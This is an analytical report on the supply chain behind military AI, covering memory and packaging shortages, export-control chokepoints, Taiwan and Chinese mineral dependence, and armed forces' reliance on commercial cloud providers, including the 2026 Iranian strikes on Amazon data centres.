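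SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company is sold out through 2029. SK Hynix's operating profit was almost 80% of its revenue in its latest quarter, a sign of how much buyers will pay. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) competes with ordinary memory for factory space. *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (TechInsights, 2026) finds that the two now sell at nearly the same price, which gives manufacturers less reason to favour AI customers.

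Packaging joins the memory to the processor. TSMC sets the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, then mounts the base on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the server. It calls this method CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced silicon. Foundries could in principle have moved some silicon from phones to AI, but hardly any HBM or packaging capacity was left to move. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on AI chip production.

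Advanced silicon became scarce too in 2026, as AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process before phone and computer makers had left it. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of all three, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the supply.

Packaging capacity grew very fast but still fell short of demand. TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites estimates of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026, plus 50,000 to 60,000 at partner firms. In June demand still exceeded supply by about 20%, and investors expected the gap to halve by the end of the year. Wei told analysts in July that tight packaging capacity "limits my customers' growth". By October TSMC was reportedly considering raising prices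 by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and new packaging equipment took up to eight months to arrive.

Nvidia has reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers at TSMC for 2026, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That is about 55% of what TSMC could package in a year at IDC's figure of 125,000 wafers a month. A shortage like this makes an embargo more effective, because a buyer who loses one supplier finds the others sold out.

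The packaging shortage should ease sooner than the memory shortage. TSMC's monthly CoWoS output may reach 200,000 wafers in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Specialist packaging firms such as Amkor and SPIL are taking orders that TSMC can't fill, and Intel offers its own packaging method. But new packaging plants need materials that are also scarce, such as T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps substrates from warping. Most T-glass comes from a single Japanese company, Nittobo.

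### Building the server

Server makers mount the finished accelerators on boards and add ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of this work, in factories in several countries. Foxconn, the largest, estimates its share of the AI server market at around 40%. The newest racks, which hold dozens of liquid-cooled accelerators, are harder to build, but an experienced electronics manufacturer can probably learn to make them in a year or two.

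### Nvidia's software

Software is another obstacle to switching from Nvidia to another make of chip. Programmers run calculations on Nvidia's chips using CUDA, which includes a programming language and libraries of ready-made routines for common tasks, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. CUDA has been free since 2007 but runs only on Nvidia's chips. Programmers have written a great deal of code for it, and a rival chip with the same rated speed may run that code slowly or not at all. AI Frontiers lists the depth of this software among the main reasons for Nvidia's strong market position.

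A military user depends more on CUDA the more directly its code addresses the chip. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that calls CUDA for them and can also call the equivalent software for AMD, Google or Huawei chips. A headquarters that runs a published language model can often move it to another make of chip within weeks, provided the new chip's software supports that model. Moving a training cluster is harder, because training spreads one job over thousands of processors, and developers tune the code that does this to particular hardware. Google trains its largest models on its own chips without CUDA, but it has far more specialist programmers than most armed forces have.

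Weapons may be harder than either to move to different chips. Engineers use Nvidia's tools to make a vision model run fast enough on a drone's small Jetson module. If they switch to a different module, they have to adapt the software and test the whole weapon again. The Russian buyer who received Chinese chips instead of American ones had a similar problem.

Washington can't withhold Nvidia's CUDA software as effectively as it can withhold chips. Installed copies keep working without Nvidia's permission, and anyone can duplicate them. A user who lost access would miss updates and support for newer chips, but an embargo would probably block those chips anyway. CUDA mainly makes switching away from Nvidia more expensive, and a military pays most of that expense only once.

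### Ranking the chokepoints

A military that needs large computing clusters relies heavily on every physical step in the chain, so the ranking below depends on the other three tests of vulnerability: how few suppliers there are, how long it takes to replace them and who can exploit the dependence. The replacement times are rough estimates for a large, well-funded country that already makes ordinary chips.

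| Rank | Step | Main suppliers | Time to replace | Governments with most legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | 10 years or more | Netherlands, United States |
| 2 | Advanced fabrication | TSMC (about 90%) | 7–10 years | Taiwan, United States |
| 3 | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | About 5 years | South Korea, United States |
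| 4 | Other process tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | 5 years or more | United States, Japan |
| 5 | Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA (together about 75%) | 5 years or more | United States |
| 6 | Advanced packaging | TSMC (most) | 2–4 years | Taiwan, United States |
| 7 | AI chip design | Nvidia (over 85%) | 2–4 years | United States |
| 8 | Server assembly | Foxconn (around 40%) | 1–2 years | Taiwan, United States |

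Process tools and design software rank below memory as chokepoints, although they may take as long to replace. A factory or designer cut off from new supplies can keep using the tools or software it already has, but every accelerator built needs more memory.

This ranking applies to a rivalry that lasts for years, but fabrication matters most in a war that lasts for months. An embargo on new EUV machines leaves the existing ones running, as long as ASML keeps servicing them. If a Chinese blockade or attack stopped TSMC's factories, deliveries of accelerators would stop after about four months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 16 weeks between fabrication and shipment. A halt in packaging alone would stop deliveries after about two months.

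The United States appears in every row because its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. In 2024, BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment and more chips. The extension and new limits on HBM brought South Korean firms operating in China under American controls. The United States also has some leverage over ASML because the company builds its EUV light sources in California.

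The other governments still matter because they license exports from their own territory and can investigate their own companies. The Dutch government stopped the 2019 sale, and Japan later restricted its toolmakers. Taiwan and South Korea also enforce controls, though AI Frontiers finds loopholes in them.

Even where American power is most direct, using it can have serious drawbacks. In May 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies.

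## The United States' own exposure: Taiwan and Chinese minerals

Beijing could trade magnets for design software in 2025 because American factories had no other source of the magnets. The United States also depends on Taiwan, a friendly supplier that China claims as its own territory and could blockade or attack.

### How much comes from Taiwan

TSMC has a 90% share of advanced chip manufacturing, and nearly all its factories for these chips are in Taiwan. So far the company runs its two newest processes, at 3 and 2 nanometres, only in Taiwan.

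There is no published figure for the share of American military AI that runs on Taiwanese chips. The share must be close to 100% for language models and other data-centre work, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their accelerators. The chips in weapons come from more varied sources. Samsung's factories in South Korea make the processor for Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, while Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that the programmable chips in the F-35 fighter came from TSMC.

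A war would probably stop TSMC's factories within days, even if no missile hit them, because they need uninterrupted power and a steady supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and technical help. A blockade could take a little longer to stop them. Finished chips leave Taiwan by air, so a blockade at sea alone would not stop exports, but Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and gets over 40% of its electricity from natural gas. *Lights Out?* (2025), a CSIS study based on 26 blockade war games, estimates that the gas would run out in about ten days and the coal in about seven weeks. The government could keep the chip factories running for a while by rationing everyone else's power.

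If the factories stopped but the airports stayed open, accelerators already in production would keep arriving for up to four months. If China also closed the airspace, deliveries would end almost immediately, except for parts that had already reached server makers elsewhere.

American forces would keep the chips they had, and these wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors or memory interrupted the job about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced chips at a rate of about 9% of the cluster a year. The Pentagon could also claim chips from civilian data centres, which hold far more than it uses. A war of a few months would therefore hurt American military AI more by limiting growth in computing power than through chip failures, when commanders would want more computing power and buyers worldwide would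 be competing for it.

Published estimates of the damage cover whole economies. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and reduce GDP by 6.7% in the United States and 16.7% in China. It expected a blockade to cost the world half as much. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put "well over" $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, but it left out sanctions, military escalation and most knock-on effects. All these figures depend on assumptions about how long the fighting lasts and who joins in, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

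### Factories in Arizona

The main American remedy is to have TSMC build chip factories in the United States. The company plans to spend $265 billion in Phoenix, where it broke ground on its fifth factory on 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at the ceremony and that TSMC corrected it. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for moving in equipment.

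| TSMC plant in Arizona | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from late 2026; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment due in September 2027; volume production due by 2030 |
| Fourth factory | Not specified | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
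| Fifth factory | Not specified | Ground broken in December 2026; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction work in 2026 |

The first factory can make silicon for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia showed the first such wafer there in October 2025. But AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process in 2026, so Phoenix will be a generation behind until late 2027. The lag is partly deliberate, because Taiwan's government requires TSMC to keep its newest process at home. In 2025, TSMC expected Arizona eventually to hold about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) describes an expansion announced in July, which should raise that share unless TSMC expands as fast in Taiwan.

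Packaging is the weak point, because TSMC still does it in Taiwan. If a blockade of Taiwan began tomorrow, the Arizona factory could keep making wafers, but nobody in America could package them in large numbers. The packaging firm Amkor is building a plant nearby but doesn't expect production before 2028. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, but chip designers would first have to adapt their products to Intel's method.

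High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from South Korea. SK Hynix's Indiana plant, which will package this memory, is also due in 2028. The substrates and the glass cloth inside them come from Japan and Taiwan. Server assembly is easier to move, and Taiwanese firms already do some of it in Texas and Mexico.

### Subsidies, tariffs and trusted suppliers

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for factories. TSMC's Arizona project won $6.6 billion of that, equal to 2.5% of what the company now intends to spend there. A tax credit is worth much more. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the cost of a qualifying plant, for plants begun by the end of 2026. That deadline may partly explain a groundbreaking in December.

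The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips but exempted those going into American data centres, so the tariff barely affects the Pentagon's suppliers. The threat of a broader tariff has had more effect. Under a trade deal with Taiwan the same month, companies that build factories in the United States may import a quota of chips free of such tariffs. Focal News' *Trump to Headline TSMC Groundbreaking in Phoenix* (2026) links TSMC's latest $100 billion investment to that deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to America, but Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said this was impossible.

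The Pentagon has its own programmes, which began more as a defence against tampering than against embargo. Since 2004 it has accredited "trusted" suppliers, whose staff and buildings meet security rules. The leading one, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so the programme can supply electronics for radios and missiles but no modern accelerator. To fill this gap, the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in 2024 under the Secure Enclave programme to make leading-edge chips in the United States for defence and intelligence users. In August 2025 the government turned that money and Intel's unpaid CHIPS grants into a stake of about 10% in the company.

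Intel now makes chips in Arizona on a process comparable to TSMC's 2-nanometre one, which gives the armed forces a domestic source of very advanced chips. But they mostly use Nvidia accelerators, which have no domestic version. Nvidia would need years to redesign them for Intel's process, and little is public about what Secure Enclave has delivered. American military AI will therefore depend on Taiwan for most new accelerators for the rest of this decade.

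### Do the chip factories protect Taiwan?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip factories deter a Chinese attack, because attacking would wreck China's own electronics industry and the United States would fight to keep the factories out of Chinese hands. The journalist Craig Addison named the idea in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

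Others think the factories invite an attack. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-linked think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. China probably could not use the factories if it seized them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the same year that an invader could not operate them without their connections to Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan credibly threaten to destroy the plants itself, to make the island less worth taking.

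Neither side has much evidence. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was founded in 1987, so chips are not the reason for the claim. They can only change how much China would lose by acting on it.

Export controls may reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that if China is cut off from TSMC, it has less to lose from the destruction of the company's factories, while the United States has more to lose because it relies on them for its lead in AI. The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small for now. The controls cover advanced AI chips and blacklisted firms, and other Chinese customers still provided 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The loss of chips is also only part of the 16.7% of GDP that Bloomberg expects a war to cost China. The argument would be stronger if the United States extended the controls to most Taiwanese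 chips or if China learned to make its own in quantity.

The Arizona plants make the United States less vulnerable, which reduces what China would gain by destroying the factories in Taiwan. Many in Taiwan fear that the plants also reduce America's reason to defend the island.

### What China controls

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a family of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them. It also produces nearly all new gallium and is the largest producer of germanium and antimony. A single weapon often contains only small amounts of these materials, but substitutes perform worse or take years to test and approve.

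- Rare-earth magnets move the fins of guided missiles and turn the motors of drones. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps them magnetic when hot.
- Gallium compounds amplify the signal in modern military radars.
- Germanium makes lenses for thermal cameras.
- Antimony goes into ammunition primers and some infrared detectors.

Chip factories need some of the same materials. Strong magnets drive the stages that position wafers in lithography machines, and a coating of yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching machines from plasma. Makers of some high-speed chips add germanium to the silicon.

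A Chinese exporter of a controlled mineral applies to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence and names the final customer and the intended use. The ministry can approve the application, refuse it or delay its decision. Beijing also learns from the applications who buys what and for which product, which is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman found in payments.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony a year later. It imposed bans in December 2024, just after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, through Announcement No. 46, which had two clauses. The first prohibited exports of all dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) explains that under the second, the ministry would in principle permit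 no exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and would examine graphite sales more strictly.

Like American chip controls, China's export ban did not stop all shipments. Reuters found that the United States imported more antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban than in almost the previous three years combined, although neither country is a major producer.

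In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers in every country. Approvals were so slow that American manufacturers began to shut down operations. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* interprets the delay as deliberate pressure on Washington to resume negotiations.

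China took its largest step on 9 October 2025. It added five more rare earths to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even where these accounted for as little as 0.1% of the value. This copied the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing would also decide case by case whether to allow exports of materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for chipmaking equipment and for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these rules before most of them took effect, after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In return, Fortune (2025) reported, the United States agreed to roll back the Affiliates Rule, which had expanded its curbs on Chinese companies by extending the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed ones.

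### What the truce leaves in place

The ministry extended the suspension of the metals ban to 27 January 2027 on 24 November 2026, three days before it was due to expire. It had already extended the pause on the October 2025 rules on 9 November, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
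|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | All dual-use exports to the US military or for military use | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for any US buyer | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their magnets, by licence, for all countries | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign goods with Chinese content, some battery materials | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

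The truce has therefore helped the armed forces least. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the military ban remains, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licences also remain. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), says the latest step extends a suspension rather than ending China's controls.

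In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, a consultant to technology companies and a critic of the chip controls, doubts that Beijing will ever license magnets for American military use. He cites a senior Chinese trade official who objected in October 2025 that China's minerals could return to it inside missile guidance systems. Triolo thinks replacements are years away despite recent American investment. The Pentagon bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, but the company's new magnet factory is not due to start until 2028. Until then, military suppliers depend on stocks, non-Chinese producers and magnets that reach them through intermediaries, which China cannot easily trace once a civilian buyer has them.

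### Bargaining at the summits

In the first eleven months of 2026, Trump and Xi met three times: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced a Board of Trade, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and better communication about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The dispute over advanced chips remained unresolved.

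The truce was due to end on 10 November. On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027 while the two governments explored what he called "a bigger deal" (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in an interview that the two sides had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions, but settled for two months because of doubts about compliance (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting there was still no agreement to extend the truce beyond January. Greer said a further extension would depend largely on whether rare earths arrived in the volume and at the pace the United States needed. He said China had raised Taiwan at the meeting but had not linked it to rare earths.

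Relations have since become more difficult. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including a 20% rate for China. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, that he thinks talks may run up to the deadline.

### Did minerals buy looser chip controls?

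Washington's reasons for relaxing its chip controls in 2025 and 2026 differ from one control to the next, though many commentators say China's hold over minerals forced the change.

China's mineral leverage over US export controls is clearest for chip-design software, which Washington restricted during the magnet shortage of 2025 and released as part of the settlement. Officials defended the release as necessary to free the magnets, Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese magnet exports to the United States rose sevenfold in June from the month before, to 353 tonnes, according to Caixin Global (2025). But the software restriction was only weeks old, and Washington may have imposed it to have something to give back. The Affiliates Rule was also new, having been in place for a month when Trump agreed to suspend it. In both cases, pressure over minerals led Washington to lift or suspend a new measure,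 while the older controls stayed in place.

The role of minerals is harder to judge in the case of Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Reuters, as PC Gamer reported. Yet in June Treasury Secretary Bessent had told a Senate hearing that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, and Lutnick had a reason to present a concession to one company as part of a national bargain. Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20, which is odd if China had bargained for it. Minerals probably contributed to the decision, but they were not the only cause.

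The claim is weakest for the more powerful H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China under licence. The truce was already in place, and Triolo credits the decision to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. They had argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Trump may have been more receptive because he wanted to preserve the truce, but nobody has produced direct evidence.

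Chinese leverage has changed what Washington is willing to negotiate. Successive administrations had treated export controls as a national security matter and kept them out of trade talks. By mid-2025 the controls were openly up for negotiation, according to TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. Triolo expects dependence on Chinese minerals to constrain American measures against China for at least a decade.

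So far the constraint has been looser than that. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting and with the truce close to expiry, the Commerce Department announced a new rule on Chinese access to computing power in third countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and China Money Network said the coming expiry of the metals suspension could test Chinese restraint. But China extended the suspension eight days after the announcement.

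## Military dependence on commercial cloud services

Armed forces increasingly rent computing power from the companies that buy most of the world's accelerators. The provider or its government can end the contract, and the data centres are large, easy to find and full of civilian data. In March 2026 Iran became the first country known to have attacked commercial cloud data centres from the air.

### How armed forces came to rent computing

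In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency hired Amazon, for about $600 million, to build a cloud for American intelligence agencies. The Pentagon wanted a similar cloud for the whole force and at first chose a single supplier, Microsoft. The 2019 contract, called JEDI, was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but Amazon contested the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department needed JWCC because none of its existing clouds both covered all three levels of secrecy (unclassified, secret and top secret) and reached from the United States to a ship or a small island (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

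JWCC allows the military to spend up to $9 billion but does not commit it to spending that much. Military offices describe what they need, and the four companies compete for each order. The companies had won more than $3 billion of work by about August 2025, according to DefenseScoop. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) reports more than 200 orders, which took an average of 45 working days each to place.

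Having four suppliers gives the Pentagon only limited protection, because a program usually runs on one company's cloud and relies on that company's own databases and access controls. Moving it to another cloud can take months of reprogramming. To address this, the planned successor to JWCC requires suppliers to let customers move data and applications out in standard formats. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) describes a ten-year contract worth up to $21.6 billion, with offers due on 6 October 2026. Only American hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on a very large scale, may bid. Smaller suppliers will have a separate marketplace.

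A military that uses one company's software also depends on any company whose cloud hosts it. The Maven Smart System, made by the American firm Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and written reports on a single map and helps staff choose targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that it runs on Amazon's cloud. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also runs there. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the 2026 strikes on Iran (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). An American targeting staff can therefore lose part of its software through a decision or failure at Palantir, Amazon or Anthropic.

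Ukrainian law required state data to stay in the country until parliament relaxed the rule a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022. A year later, the government allowed the military to host Delta, its battlefield map, on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles were less likely to reach it.

A military that owns all its computers has to buy enough for its busiest periods or run short during them. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry. When the Israeli army invaded Gaza in October 2023, the extra users overloaded its internal cloud, according to remarks by the colonel in charge of its computing unit that +972 Magazine published in 2024. The army then bought more capacity from the commercial providers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*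 quotes the army's view that these providers' AI services brought "significant operational effectiveness".

### Public cloud, isolated regions and owned hardware

Military cloud computing takes three main forms, which fail in different ways.

| | Public cloud | Isolated classified region | Hardware the force owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Data centres shared with civilian customers | Separate facilities and networks for government users | Bases, ships, vehicles or military data centres |
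| Operator | The provider | The provider's security-cleared staff | The force or its contractor |
| If the provider stops cooperating | Access can end at once | Depends on who controls the site and its staff | Machines keep working but get no updates |
| If the long-distance link fails | Access ends | Access ends | Local work continues |
| Extra capacity in a crisis | Large | Limited | Only what the force has already installed |

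The Pentagon sorts cloud work by "impact level". Level 2 covers information fit for public release, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified as secret. AFCEA reports that most JWCC work is at Levels 5 and 6. The companies usually run such work on infrastructure reserved for government customers. Kahn writes that the Pentagon's command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. The same companies do serve all these customers, but Kahn probably exaggerates how much the military shares machines with civilian users.

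Reserved infrastructure can also reduce the risk of a broken connection. The US Navy's orders under JWCC include private infrastructure and dedicated links for this purpose, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). Amazon also sells the Pentagon modular data centres that troops can install where connections are poor.

### When a provider refuses

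In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the image-recognition programme that grew into the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

Microsoft went further in September 2025, when it withdrew services that a customer was already using. The Guardian and its partners had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The withdrawal probably did limited damage, because the unit had seven weeks' warning. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within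 days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. The rest of the Israeli military kept its Microsoft services.

A customer can try to use its contract to stop a cloud provider from refusing service. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting the country's access, even if its use breaks their normal terms. Such a clause makes refusal costly for the company, but it cannot bind the company's government.

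The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which had supplied Claude to classified networks, allow "any lawful use" of it. The company insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks instead. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the label that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel label issued under another law. Neither ruling decided the main case.

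The Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic but could not immediately do without Claude. According to Just Security, Hegseth planned to keep the model in military systems for up to six months, and forces reportedly used it against Iran the day after the announcement. Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's isolated networks. If that is true, the company could have withheld newer versions and technical support, but not the copy the Pentagon already had.

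### When the provider's government orders a cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Software built on either model had to use a different one for 19 days.

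An order to a company that serves its model from its own data centres takes effect as soon as the company changes its settings. Controls on chips cannot work as quickly because they leave installed chips running. The June order suggests that export controls now give Washington some power to make internet companies cut off another country, which Farrell and Newman found it lacked in 2019.

The US government has used similar power against an armed force at war. In March 2025, while Trump was pressing Ukraine to negotiate, it suspended Ukrainian access to a government service that distributes satellite images from the American company Maxar. It restored access about a week later. In a disputed case, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025. Microsoft says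 it never stopped serving the court.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive, testifying under oath, told a French senator he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so encryption alone gives less protection to a running AI system.

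### The attacks of 1 March 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third data centre, in Bahrain, also damaged it. The drones caused structural damage and cut power, firefighters shut off the generators, and the water used against the fires ruined more equipment. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 services were disrupted.

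Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had planned for the loss of a data centre. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones". Each zone has its own power and cooling, but the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A customer that keeps copies in several zones can continue operating if one fails.

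Running a service across several zones protects it well against independent faults. If each of three zones failed at random on one day in a thousand, two would fail on the same day about three times in a million days, or once in 900 years. That estimate does not apply when an attacker targets two zones on the same morning. AWS's UAE region lost two of its three zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists three large banks, two payment firms and the delivery and ride-hailing company Careem among those disrupted.

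Amazon was slow to disclose the cause of the disruption. It first described a problem with power and connections, and confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after its first report of disruption, according to The Stack. It urged customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", as 404 Media reported. Amazon at first expected repairs to take at least a day, but on 30 April it expected them to take several months, and 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). In September it gave up on recovering some of the data.

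Iran meanwhile claimed further strikes, and Amazon has confirmed only some of the damage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two data centres in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | Amazon |
| 2 April | Strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| April | A second zone in Bahrain fails, taking the whole region offline | Amazon |
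| July | At least two more strikes on Amazon in Bahrain, one with cruise missiles | Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones, is lost for good | Amazon |

The April claim, reported in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), is at least consistent with the failure of the second zone in Bahrain. The July claims are less certain because neither Amazon nor officials had responded when Euronews (2026) and NDTV published them, and because the region was already offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work continues on the other two UAE zones and that Amazon will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

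Most customers had re-established themselves in other regions by September, according to an AWS statement reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept their only copy in the data centers that were hit.

### What happened to military computing

Iran's Fars news agency wrote that the Guards had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. Tom's Hardware makes the stronger claim that the Guards attacked the site because it hosted American military work. Fars's wording implies that Iran did not know whether it did. Amazon declined to comment.

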